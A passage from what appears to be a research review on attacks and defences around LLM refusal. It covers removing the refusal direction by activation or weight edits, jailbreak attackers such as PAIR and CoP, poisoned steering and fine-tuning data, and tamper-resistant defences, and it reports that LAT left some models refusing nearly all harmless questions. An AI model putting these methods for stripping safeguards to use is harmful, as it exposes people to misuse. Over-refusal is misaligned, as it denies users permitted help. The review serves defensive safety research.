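AdaSteer and two of the three fine-tuned defences gave little protection, while the third, TAR, more than halved the score. The test can't show whether steering or fine-tuning protects better, because AdaSteer was the only steering defence in it and ran on different base models from the fine-tuned defences. Chen, Dong and Xie also left AdaSteer running during the attack, though an attacker with this much control over the serving software could switch it off.

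TAR's lead is smaller than it appears in the table. With different attack settings, its harmfulness score rose to 0.56. A model can also score low because it answers everything badly. R2D2, another fine-tuned defence, scored 0.45 at first, but it often replied that it could not help, even when the request was harmless. After Chen, Dong and Xie adjusted their attack to allow for this, its score rose to 0.81.

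### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, prepares a model for altered activations by altering them during training. Let f be the part of the model up to a chosen layer, g the rest of the model, and θ the weights of both. For a prompt x and a desired answer y, training solves

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)]

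Here δ is a change to the activations, ε limits its size, and L is the loss, which is large when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer. The inner step looks for the change within that limit that raises the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite that change. If three possible changes had losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, training would adjust the weights to reduce the loss of 3.

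ReFAT always makes the same kind of change, removing the refusal direction. LAT searches for harmful changes, so it covers more of them, but only up to the size limit, which an attacker can exceed.

LAT's results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. The LAT model's harmfulness score was 0.29 when Chen, Dong and Xie removed the refusal direction in the usual way, but 0.84 under their own, stronger attack. The corresponding scores for circuit breakers were 0.10 and 0.81. A defence that looks strong against one change to the activations can therefore fail against another that needs the same access.

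Muhamed and colleagues found a second problem, over-refusal. On Llama 3 8B, LAT reduced the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 85.1 to 6.8 per cent, but the model answered 20.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 94.8 per cent. When they trained Yi 1.5 9B and Qwen3 8B with LAT, every such attack failed, but the models answered almost no harmless questions. LAT worked better on Mistral 7B, where 4.2 per cent of attacks succeeded and the model answered 63.6 per cent of the harmless questions. They tried only three to five settings per model, so a longer search might give a better balance.

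### Layer-wise adversarial patch training

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, use random noise instead of searching for the worst change. They collected 4,862 cases in which noise at one layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), trains on 60 per cent of these cases by minimising

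L = CE(g(h + δ), y)

Here h is the activation at the layer where the noise caused the damage, δ is fresh random noise scaled to the activation's normal range, and y is the model's original safe answer. CE stands for cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to write y. Training lasts 20 steps, which took less than a minute on Llama 3.1 8B.

The training can harm general ability, so Gu and colleagues blend the trained weights θ_a with the original weights θ_b:

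θ = λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b

They choose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on a test of common-sense questions within five points of the original model's. At λ = 0.1, for example, the final model keeps a tenth of the change that training made.

The table gives the attack success rate at each model's weakest layer, in per cent, and the number of that layer.

| Model | λ | Success before | Success after | Weakest layer before | Weakest layer after |
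|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.2 | 33 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.5 | 60 | 28 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.3 | 44 | 25 | 27 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 0.5 | 36 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 23 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.1 | 35 | 30 | 17 | 14 |

The two models that kept half of the training change had the largest drops, and the one that kept a tenth had the smallest. The smallest drop could easily be due to chance, because when Gu and colleagues attacked the untrained Llama 3.1 8B chat model with three different sets of random noise, success at the weakest layer ranged from 42 to 65 per cent.

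Training changed which layer was weakest in every model. Training at one layer also made other layers more robust, so the method did more than shift the weakness, but Gu and colleagues warn of a "whack-a-mole" with weaknesses that keep reappearing. An attacker can also pick a different layer for each request. Before training, noise at one layer or another broke the Llama 3.1 8B chat model on 92 per cent of requests, although no single layer accounted for even half of them.

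These results are for random noise, which is a weak attack. At the weakest layer of the untrained Llama chat model, changes chosen using gradients succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for random noise in the same test. LAT deals with this problem more directly by searching for the worst change, but it takes much more computing.

### TAR and training against altered weights

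TAR (tampering attack resistance) applies the same idea to weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training, and then solve

min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The function attack(θ) gives the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model for several steps. L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and E averages this over several attacks. L_retain protects ordinary ability by penalising both poor predictions on harmless text and activations that differ from the starting model's. The two λ values set the balance between these aims.

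Calculating the exact effect of a weight on L_TR would mean tracing it through every step of the simulated attack. TAR instead treats the change made by the attack as a constant. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ = 1, the attack adds 2 to it, and the loss is the square of the result. The attacked weight is 3, the loss is 9, and the slope of the loss there is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight by 0.6, to 0.4. If the attack adds 2 again, the attacked weight is 2.4 and the loss falls to 5.76. The approximation is poor if the attack makes a very different change when it starts from the new weight.

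The choice of L_TR was crucial. To stop a model from relearning dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's training loss. The model learned to make this loss very high for the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about its next token worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back for its whole run. For refusal, they used the DPO loss, with refusals as the preferred answers.

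TAR was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many unlike those used in training. In tests on dangerous knowledge, it resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general knowledge, and it withstood attacks of hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The attacker is assumed to have limited computing power, since someone with enough to train a comparable model from scratch would not need to attack this one.

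TAR also did best against the activation attacks of Chen, Dong and Xie, although its developers had not trained it to resist them. Chen, Dong and Xie explain this with the inclusion argument, but they did not compare TAR with an otherwise identical model trained against activation changes, so other differences between the defences could explain the result.

### How long trained safeguards last

Fine-tuning easily removes standard refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues describe earlier work in which it broke down after a handful of steps. TAR withstands hundreds of steps, a large improvement, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can keep training, and nobody can take the copy back.

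Papers on defences against malicious fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in other researchers' tests the best defences lasted several hundred, according to an earlier review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between published and adaptive tests of prompt defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken when the training continues.

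Step counts also depend on the data, the learning rate and the batch size, so a defence that lasts 500 steps in one test is not necessarily stronger than one that lasts 300 in another. The cost of removing the safeguard is a more useful measure for a developer deciding whether to publish a model. None of these figures measures a steering defence under the same attack.

### Embedded steering under further training

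A steering edit embedded in a model's weights remains when the weights are published, unlike a run-time edit, but further training may undo its effect. Glass and colleagues tested this in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, first in an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, and then in a fuller version.

They embedded two edits separately. One suppressed refusal, and the other strengthened a direction that made answers shorter when the user asked for a brief reply. They then trained all the weights with two ordinary methods, neither designed to reverse the edits. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good answers, about 0.1 per cent of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model scored the answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

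| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| Edit embedded | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edit embedded, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edit embedded, then RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of an edit's effect survives training by dividing the difference that remains afterwards by the difference the edit originally made. For the smallest Llama model, the edit cut refusals from 97 to 8 per cent and supervised fine-tuning raised them to 63 per cent, so the surviving share is (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 38 per cent. Across the five models, supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 69 per cent of the refusal edit's effect, while RLHF removed only 2 per cent. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this gap does not show that RLHF inherently removes less of an edit's effect.

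The average for shorter answers does not show how much the models differed. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit kept its full effect in all three Llama models but lost most of it in Qwen3 14B and all of it in SOLAR 10.7B. A developer therefore cannot assume that an edit that survives fine-tuning in one model will survive it in another.

Training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of an edit in any of the 20 runs, even when the behaviour had largely returned. The models apparently learned to refuse in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Developers therefore need to test the model's behaviour again, because checking that an embedded defence is still in the weights does not show that it still works.

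Neither edit was a defence, which limits what we can learn about safety from the study. The refusal edit weakened refusal, and the training data contained refusals that worked against it. Those examples would have reinforced an edit that strengthened refusal, but a hostile user could choose data that opposed such an edit. Glass and colleagues expect an edit to last if later training does not contradict it, and their results generally fit this, apart from the shorter answers in two models.

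The closest comparison with fine-tuning comes from Glass and colleagues' control runs, which gave the original models the same supervised training without the embedded steering. The average refusal rate rose slightly, from 90 to 94 per cent, so the developers' refusal training survived, while the edit against it mostly failed. This does not show that trained behaviour is more durable than embedded steering, because the data favoured refusal both times. A fair test would produce the same behaviour by both methods and then apply the same further training. Glass and colleagues name the lack of such a comparison as a limitation.

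For companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, they recommend run-time steering over embedding, because the company can recalculate the vector after the customer's training. Herbster and colleagues' results support this advice, since their honesty vector still worked on a fine-tuned copy of Llama without recalculation.

### Decoy Direction Optimization

A developer can also use an embedded edit to make other people's steering fail. The usual attack on refusal depends on finding the refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and ordinary prompts. Muhamed and colleagues' Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a large, harmless difference between the two sets of activations, so the comparison finds mostly the decoy.

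DDO rewrites a small number of MLP neurons that normally have little influence. Each one measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, a, and writes a decoy direction u into the residual stream:

δ = s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

The constant s sets the strength of the response and β sets its sharpness, while σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. With both constants equal to 1, a prompt at a = 3 produces a push of about 8.6, and a prompt at a = −3 produces a push of about 0.4. The decoy direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the push is not meant to make the model refuse more.

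In form, this is gated steering embedded in the weights, but gradient descent chooses the decoy directions, so one could equally call DDO the fine-tuning of a few neurons. Training uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and has four aims:

- The model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Its answers to harmless requests should stay close to the original model's.
- Its behaviour should change little when the training software simulates the attack.
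- It should begin a refusal with the first word, instead of agreeing and then changing its mind.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the direction that the attacker removes can match the true refusal direction. For an attacker who removes one direction, in the idealised case where the decoys are exactly perpendicular to refusal, it is

overlap ≤ ρ_R/(σ₁ − ρ)

Here σ₁ is the strength of the decoy, ρ is the size of the rest of the measured difference, and ρ_R is the part of that rest that concerns refusal. If harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction and the decoy adds a difference of 30, the limit is 3/(30 − 3), or about 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match.

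A small overlap does not prove that refusal survives, so the case for DDO rests on its test results. In the example, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 30), and removing that direction erases all of it at that point, including the 3. To refuse, the model must then rely on differences between individual prompts or on information from elsewhere in the network.

### DDO beside fine-tuned defences

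The main test of DDO, unlike the test of AdaSteer, compares it with fine-tuned defences on one base model, Llama 3 8B, under the same attacks. The activation column below averages results across four versions of an attack that removes the refusal direction while the model runs. The weight column gives the best of 200 automated attempts to edit refusal out of the weights. RepBend is a fine-tuned defence that reshapes a model's activations during training. All figures are percentages.

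| Defence | Activation attacks that succeed | Weight attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

DDO did about as well as the best fine-tuned defences against the activation attacks. Of these defences, only RepBend did better than DDO against weight editing. The fine-tuned defences differed from one another far more than DDO differed from the best of them. LAT and ReFAT, which train against altered activations, gave almost no protection against edited weights. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend makes refusal harder to edit out by spreading it over many weights.

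All the leading defences weakened when the attacker had up to eight rounds to adapt. The attack's highest success rate was 58 per cent against RepBend, 60 against ReFAT, 65 against DDO and 75 against circuit breakers. For this test, Muhamed and colleagues used a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, which differs from the version in the table. The attack also damaged the models. On a conversation test, the models scored 5.82 out of 10 with DDO, 6.17 with RepBend and 4.01 with ReFAT after the eighth round, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama.

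When the total strength of the decoys is fixed, using more of them makes each one weaker. If a developer divides a total strength of B evenly among k independent directions, each gets B/√k, so each of four directions has half the strength of a single one. In one set of tests, using four groups of decoys instead of one raised the success rate from 10 to 27 per cent for an attacker who removed a single direction, but lowered it from 5 to 2 per cent for an attacker who removed 16.

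How the edit is trained matters more than its form. Decoys pointing in random perpendicular directions let 72.3 per cent of activation attacks through, compared with 1.8 per cent for trained decoys. This agrees with the earlier finding that defences of the same form can differ greatly in robustness. Several linear edits that Muhamed and colleagues tried as alternatives also failed once the attacker took new measurements of the edited model, and 68 to 92 per cent of attacks succeeded. DDO's response to a prompt is nonlinear, which fits the prediction that changes that vary with the input are harder to cancel, but the linear edits also differed from DDO in other ways.

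On five further model families, DDO kept the success rate of activation attacks at 8 per cent or less. The fine-tuned defences were less consistent. Circuit breakers stopped every attack on Yi 1.5 9B but let through 77.6 per cent on Qwen3 8B, and RepBend let through 81.0 per cent on Mistral 7B. This comparison probably favours DDO, because Muhamed and colleagues searched 30 combinations of settings for it on each model and only three to five for each fine-tuned defence. The larger search also reduces DDO's speed advantage. One run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the others, but a developer has to run the whole search.

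The same study also tests attackers who can only send text, so it compares the two approaches on one base model, which the earlier jailbreak tests did not do. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, succeeded in 55.1 per cent of attempts without a defence, 37.5 per cent with DDO, 32.1 per cent with circuit breakers and 38.8 per cent with RepBend. Confusing an attacker's search for the refusal direction helps little against attacks that work through the meaning of the words.

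Muhamed and colleagues did not test DDO against Chen, Dong and Xie's stronger activation attack, which broke circuit breakers and LAT after simpler attacks had mostly failed. They also excluded attackers who fine-tune the model, arguing that most people who remove safeguards use ready-made editing tools. DDO may therefore deter casual users of those tools, but its results cannot be compared with TAR's. We do not know how many steps of an attacker's fine-tuning it would withstand.

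## Experiments: how each method can weaken safety by accident

Developers often steer or fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting a particular output format, but either method can make the model easier to misuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened safety more than steering did when researchers asked directly for something harmful. Damage from steering is often harder to notice because it may appear only when somebody adds a jailbreak prompt.

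### Steering for compliance or JSON output

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made two kinds of steering vector from harmless data. The compliance vector was meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, and came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. The JSON vector came from 400 pairs of requests, with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that software can read. In their tests, the attacker could only send text.

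Both vectors worked as intended. With the JSON vector, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that were valid JSON rose from 61 to 74 per cent. The compliance vector cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2 per cent to none. But with that vector, Llama 3 8B also answered 38.5 per cent of 400 plainly harmful requests, up from 2 per cent without it. With the JSON vector, Llama 2 7B answered 11.5 per cent of the harmful requests, up from none, even though formatting has nothing to do with refusal.

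The next test used three automated attackers that rewrite a request in response to the model's replies. The table gives their success rates on Llama 2 7B, in per cent.

| Attacker | Harmful requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77 | 95 | 89 |
| PAIR | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP | 50 | 20 | 34 | 26 |

PAIR's success rate rose from 10 to 14 per cent, but this is only two extra successes, so the CoP results are much stronger evidence. With the compliance vector, CoP's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 73 to 93 per cent.

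The size of the loss depends on the judge. On another set of harmful requests, compliance steering greatly reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B under both automated judges, from 25 to 11 per cent under one and from 86 to 30 per cent under the other.

Steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of a reply, where a chat model usually starts either to refuse or to answer. This may explain why a formatting vector affects safety. When a reply opens with a JSON bracket instead of the apology that usually starts a refusal, the model tends to continue in the way it began.

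### Three tests of over-refusal steering

Steering to reduce over-refusal is riskier than steering for format, because it acts directly on refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of doing it on four models of 2 to 8 billion weights. They built the vectors to make the model answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous while still refusing harmful ones. They then ran three kinds of test for side effects:

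- General ability covers fluency, exam questions and school maths.
- Control means safety on plainly harmful requests.
- Robustness means safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt in front. The researchers combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 requests.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row shows the original scores in per cent, and the other rows show changes from those scores in percentage points. Each safety score is the share of replies that an automated judge labelled harmless.

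| Steering method | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | MMLU | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of averages | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | +4 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

Steering mostly passed the test of general ability. The clear exception was the trained vector on Qwen 2.5 7B, which cut the MMLU score from 62 to 33 per cent. Steering also mostly passed the test on plain requests, but safety fell by 10 points with the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and by 7 or 8 points with three of the methods on Llama 3.2 3B.

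Steering lowered safety on the jailbreak test in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 19 to 30 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 5 to 18 points on the other three models. A developer who checked only exam scores and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors.

A simple model of refusal explains this pattern. Suppose that the model refuses when a harmfulness score w·h is above zero, where h is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Xiong and colleagues point out that adding a vector v with strength α changes every score by the same amount:

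w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If a plain harmful request scores 3 and steering lowers all scores by 1.5, the request still scores 1.5 and the model refuses it. If a jailbreak prompt has already reduced the score to 1, the same steering lowers it to −0.5 and the model answers. The activations Goyal and Daumé recorded fit this account, because harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did.

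But the account cannot be complete. Partial orthogonalisation uses a direction at right angles to the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it should not change the score, yet it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25 points. Refusal must therefore depend on more than that one direction.

### How far the refusal direction predicts the damage

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The vectors that lowered it tended to point along the refusal direction. One of these also made the models refuse many more harmless requests, as BiPO does.

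For every model except the smallest, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in how the vector changed the success of one attack. A developer can calculate this similarity before steering the model, so it is useful as a warning. It is much less useful for fixing the vectors. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from them, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model.

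Steering may weaken safety partly because any change to the activations can do so, whatever its direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 per cent to between 2 and 27 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt.

### Repairing a steering vector

*Steering Externalities* prevented most of the damage with a small change to the data, building a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with willing replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, Llama 3 8B answered 5 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 36 per cent for the old vector in the same test and 4 per cent without steering. CoP's success rate fell from 93 to 76 per cent, close to the 73 per cent without steering. The model still refused only 1 per cent of harmless requests.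 This result is for one model, but it suggests that the loss of safety came largely from how the vector was made.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, repair existing steering vectors. They remove one direction from the vector, as Li and colleagues did with the refusal direction, but they use gradient descent to find the direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful prompts. They limit how much the intended effect may change and how many more harmless requests the model may refuse.

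The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over three steered traits and seven kinds of prompt, including plain requests.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the repaired vectors kept 88 per cent of the intended effect on Qwen 2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Refusals of harmless prompts were at most about 3 points above the unsteered level. The search used only three of the attacks, but the repair also worked against three others. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success a little further but lost more than half of the intended effect.

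The original and repaired vectors have the same form, so the difference in safety between them comes entirely from their values.

Attackers can also damage a vector deliberately. Crisostomi, Minut and Masi (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, found that tampering with a shared steering dataset could raise attack success to between 20 and 55 per cent while the vector still steered the model as advertised.

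### Persona steering and changed wording

Steering can also lose its effect when somebody rewords the input. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models of 1.5 to 30 billion weights, using yes-or-no questions about six personas, such as a conscientious one. They steered each model towards each persona with four methods: a difference of averages, principal component analysis, a linear probe, and a method that learns a different edit for each input. Automated tools then searched for rewordings that roughly kept the meaning but made the persona's answer less likely.

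Their main measure is directional robustness. For a question x, let P be the probability of the answer that fits the persona, and define

LD(x) = log[P/(1 − P)]

gain(x) = LD(x) with steering − LD(x) without steering

If steering raises P from 0.50 to 0.73, LD rises from 0 to about 1, so the gain is about 1. If steering lowers P from 0.60 to 0.50 on the reworded question, the gain is about −0.4, and steering now has the opposite of its intended effect. Directional robustness is the share of questions whose gain is still positive after rewording. It includes only questions where the steered model gave the persona's answer a probability above 0.3 before rewording.

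The rate at which steering pushed the right way fell most, from 74 to 10 per cent, with principal component analysis on Qwen3 14B and a persona that wants to improve itself. In other cases the rate did not change, often because it was already at 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. None of the four methods was consistently robust. Making vectors from reworded questions restored some of the lost effect for two of them, mainly on the larger models.

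The 64-point figure is less serious than it sounds because steering had almost no effect in that setting. The average probability of the persona's answer was 0.80 without steering and 0.81 with it. Directional robustness counts only the sign of the gain, and a tiny positive gain can easily become slightly negative. The search also targeted the steered model's answer rather than the gain from steering, so some of its successes probably came from the model's own sensitivity to wording. Le and Le did not run the same search on a fine-tuned model, which might have been just as sensitive.

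Persona steering is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a safety vector would lose. A refusal vector often changes behaviour dramatically, and its success depends on the whole reply rather than the probability of one word. Refusal steering has also been more robust to ordinary rewording. With AdaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the harmful requests in *PatchBench*, which include paraphrases and translations, although nobody had searched for those variants to defeat AdaSteer. The persona results are a good reason to run such a search against a refusal vector, starting with the simplest rewordings.

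### Models that recover from steering

A model sometimes counteracts a steering edit while it is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began its answer to a question about probability by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation.

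Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered replies. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These figures exclude replies in which the model corrected course without saying so.

The model can restart without detecting the edit itself. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and those restarts nearly always succeeded. Under steering, only about half of its restarts improved the answer. The model's own text also helps it stay on topic after a restart. On a relevance scale, continuations under steering averaged 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening, and 54.5 when the model had just corrected itself. The researchers cannot yet explain the gap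 between the last two figures.

Recovery could harm or help a defender. If a refusal vector makes a model refuse a harmful request, the model might recover and answer it. Recovery would help if the vector had wrongly made the model refuse a harmless request, and it could also help a model resist an attacker who steers it. McKenzie and colleagues did not test refusal steering, where the recovery rate might be very different, because a refusal is a sensible reply to a harmful request and leaves the model less to correct.

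An instruction in the prompt to return to the subject raised the recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Someone who can only send text may therefore have some influence over how long a steering edit holds. Tests of steering defences should judge the whole reply, because a model that refuses in the first sentence may abandon the refusal later.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have known for longer that fine-tuning has the same problem. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on common harmless datasets could weaken a model's safeguards, though less than training on harmful data.

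The largest recent measurement comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using 1,600 harmless examples for each LoRA version. The share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

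The kind of training data made a large difference. Training with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Training on maths problems or medical questions rarely weakened it, although maths problems did in OLMo 2 13B. Versions that differed only in the random seed for training usually ended within a few points of one another, but in one case they were 26 points apart. A developer therefore has to test each fine-tuned model, even if an earlier one trained on the same data was safe.

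The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. The separation shrank just before the answer begins, where a model's tendency to refuse is easiest to detect. Versions that had lost refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation there, compared with 87 per cent for versions that still refused.

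After fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones, much as they did when Xiong and colleagues steered models towards compliance or JSON output. Steering and fine-tuning may therefore weaken refusal in a similar way, although neither study proves that this movement is the cause.

Attackers can also poison training data. According to *Steering Externalities*, Qi and colleagues found that a small number of hostile examples could remove a model's safeguards. Filtering the data for harmful content does not stop every attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack through an online fine-tuning service that used data containing nothing harmful to weaken refusal in smaller models.

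### Comparing the damage on one model

Llama 3.1 8B appears in studies of both methods. The table gives the percentage of plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak prompt, that led to a harmful reply. Ranges show how results varied across steering methods, or across datasets and random seeds.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to reduce over-refusal | 3 | 2–13 |
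| LoRA on maths or medical questions | 0.7 | 0.3–1.4 |
| LoRA on general or coding instructions | 0.7 | 34–59 |
| Full fine-tuning on general or coding instructions | 0.7 | 54–84 |

The steering and fine-tuning figures come from different requests and judges, so small differences between them are not meaningful, but the gap between 13 and 34 per cent is probably real. Li and Kasneci's results on this model are consistent with this. Their original vectors raised the success rate of plain requests by an average of 8 points at normal strength and 24 points at 1.5 times that strength.

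This comparison favours steering in one respect, because Goyal and Daumé built their vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests, while the fine-tuning was not designed to do so. Xiong and colleagues' first compliance vector lacked this safeguard and raised the share of harmful replies to 38.5 per cent on the slightly older Llama 3 8B, a figure within the range for LoRA. Including refusals in the training data may protect fine-tuned models too, as it apparently did in Glass and colleagues' control runs.

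Cao and colleagues did not add jailbreak prompts, so there is no fine-tuning figure to compare with steering's worst result. Fine-tuned models might lose even more safety under jailbreak prompts, since they lost more on plain requests.

### Finding and undoing the damage

Fine-tuning damage of this size is easy to find, because anyone who sends a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B a hundred plainly harmful requests will notice if it answers 34 or more. Applying the original model's probe just before the answer begins is quicker. It takes one pass through the model per request and no judge, and it ranked the versions of each model fairly well by how much refusal they had lost. But the probe score does not carry over from one model to another, so it cannot replace a test of behaviour.

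Tests for damage from steering need to include jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests, because most of the damage in the over-refusal study did not show up with plain requests. The tests also need to use the vector, layer and strength that the developer will deploy. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever any of these settings changes.

An operator can undo the damage by reversing the change, which is simpler for steering and LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but this also removes the benefit the developer wanted. Restoring safety while keeping the benefit is harder. Li and Kasneci's method does this for steering on three models. For fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues leave open whether the model's surviving ability to recognise harmful requests can be used to restore refusal. An embedded steering edit might restore refusal, but further training can undo its effect, so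 the developer would have to check the repair after every later round of fine-tuning.
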